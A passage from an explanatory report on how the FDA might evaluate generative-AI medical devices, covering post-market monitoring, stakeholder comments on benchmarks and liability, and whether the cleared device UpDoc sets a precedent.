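The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterward. According to WSGR, the company could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after updates, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual declines in performance. Repeating the benchmarks would be especially useful after the supplier changes the underlying model, because the earlier scores would be for a different version of the device.

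Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before launch measures one version at one time and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. However, monitoring finds those failures after patients have encountered them. A company may also never learn that a patient reassured by its product later went to the hospital. Lenz notes that an FDA guidance document already allows a similar trade for some devices, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

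### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs professionals. The comments gave widely differing advice. Disagreement over benchmarks is partly about who should write the tests and partly about how general the tests should be.

Innolitics, which said it would file a comment, favors a common exam over a separate test for each company, because FDA reviewers could then compare scores across submissions. It likens the exam to public leaderboards, where each new model is graded on mathematics, science and coding. Engineers shared ECG recordings in the 1970s for the same reason. The argument is strongest for skills that many devices need, such as recognizing a stroke, and weaker for a device with an unusual task.

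The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and model developers, wants tests tied to each device's intended use. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it objects to broad claims of "competency", which could imply that software has general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests that show whether a device can perform particular tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognizing when to escalate, where the device is unreliable, and what uncertainties remain.

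The Chamber says that the FDA should develop common standards with industry and standards bodies, which is how the ECG standard came about. It also wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on the risk grid, and it opposes treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. A tool that prepares a patient for an appointment, for example, carries less risk than one that tells the patient to change a dose today.

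A standard could partly reconcile these positions by fixing the scoring method and a shared set of emergency cases, while each company added tests for its own product. Agreeing on who controls the standard would be harder, because model developers and device makers would know their products best but would also benefit from easy tests.

Groups representing healthcare providers are more concerned about who is responsible for mistakes. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that these groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, since the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. A company can remain responsible for its product even if an independent party tests it.

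Some of these divisions predate the discussion paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that in an earlier round of comments, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways. But the technology trade group CTA complained in an earlier letter to the FDA that there were no standardized protocols for proving that generative AI tools are accurate, which it said made it harder for healthcare providers and insurers to adopt them.

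### Whether an authorized device already uses a language model

Sources disagree about whether the FDA has already authorized a device that uses generative AI. Innolitics says it has, and cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared through the 510(k) process on December 23, 2025 (number K253281). Innolitics describes UpDoc as a narrow language model function that a clinician supervises. MedTech Dive, writing after the discussion paper came out, says no medical device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way".

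The sources may disagree because they are describing different parts of the product. Innolitics also describes UpDoc as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside", meaning that a language model talks with the patient but fixed rules determine the medical output. In an earlier document, FDA defined a generative AI device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". A conversation that collects the facts for a medical decision could meet that definition even if the model doesn't make the decision. MedTech Dive may be using a narrower definition or counting only products already on sale.

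The FDA's 510(k) summary is the document to check before citing UpDoc as a precedent, since Innolitics' description and news reports don't determine what the agency cleared. If Innolitics is right, UpDoc is a precedent for supervised software that follows fixed rules, not for a chatbot that chooses treatments itself.

A design like this would make testing easier but wouldn't remove the need for language benchmarks. Engineers can check fixed rules with ordinary software tests, including every threshold at which the advice changes. But if a patient reported a blood sugar reading of 115 and the model recorded it as 150, the advice would be based on the wrong number even if the rules worked correctly. The company would have to test the conversation with different accents, background noise and patients who correct themselves mid-sentence.
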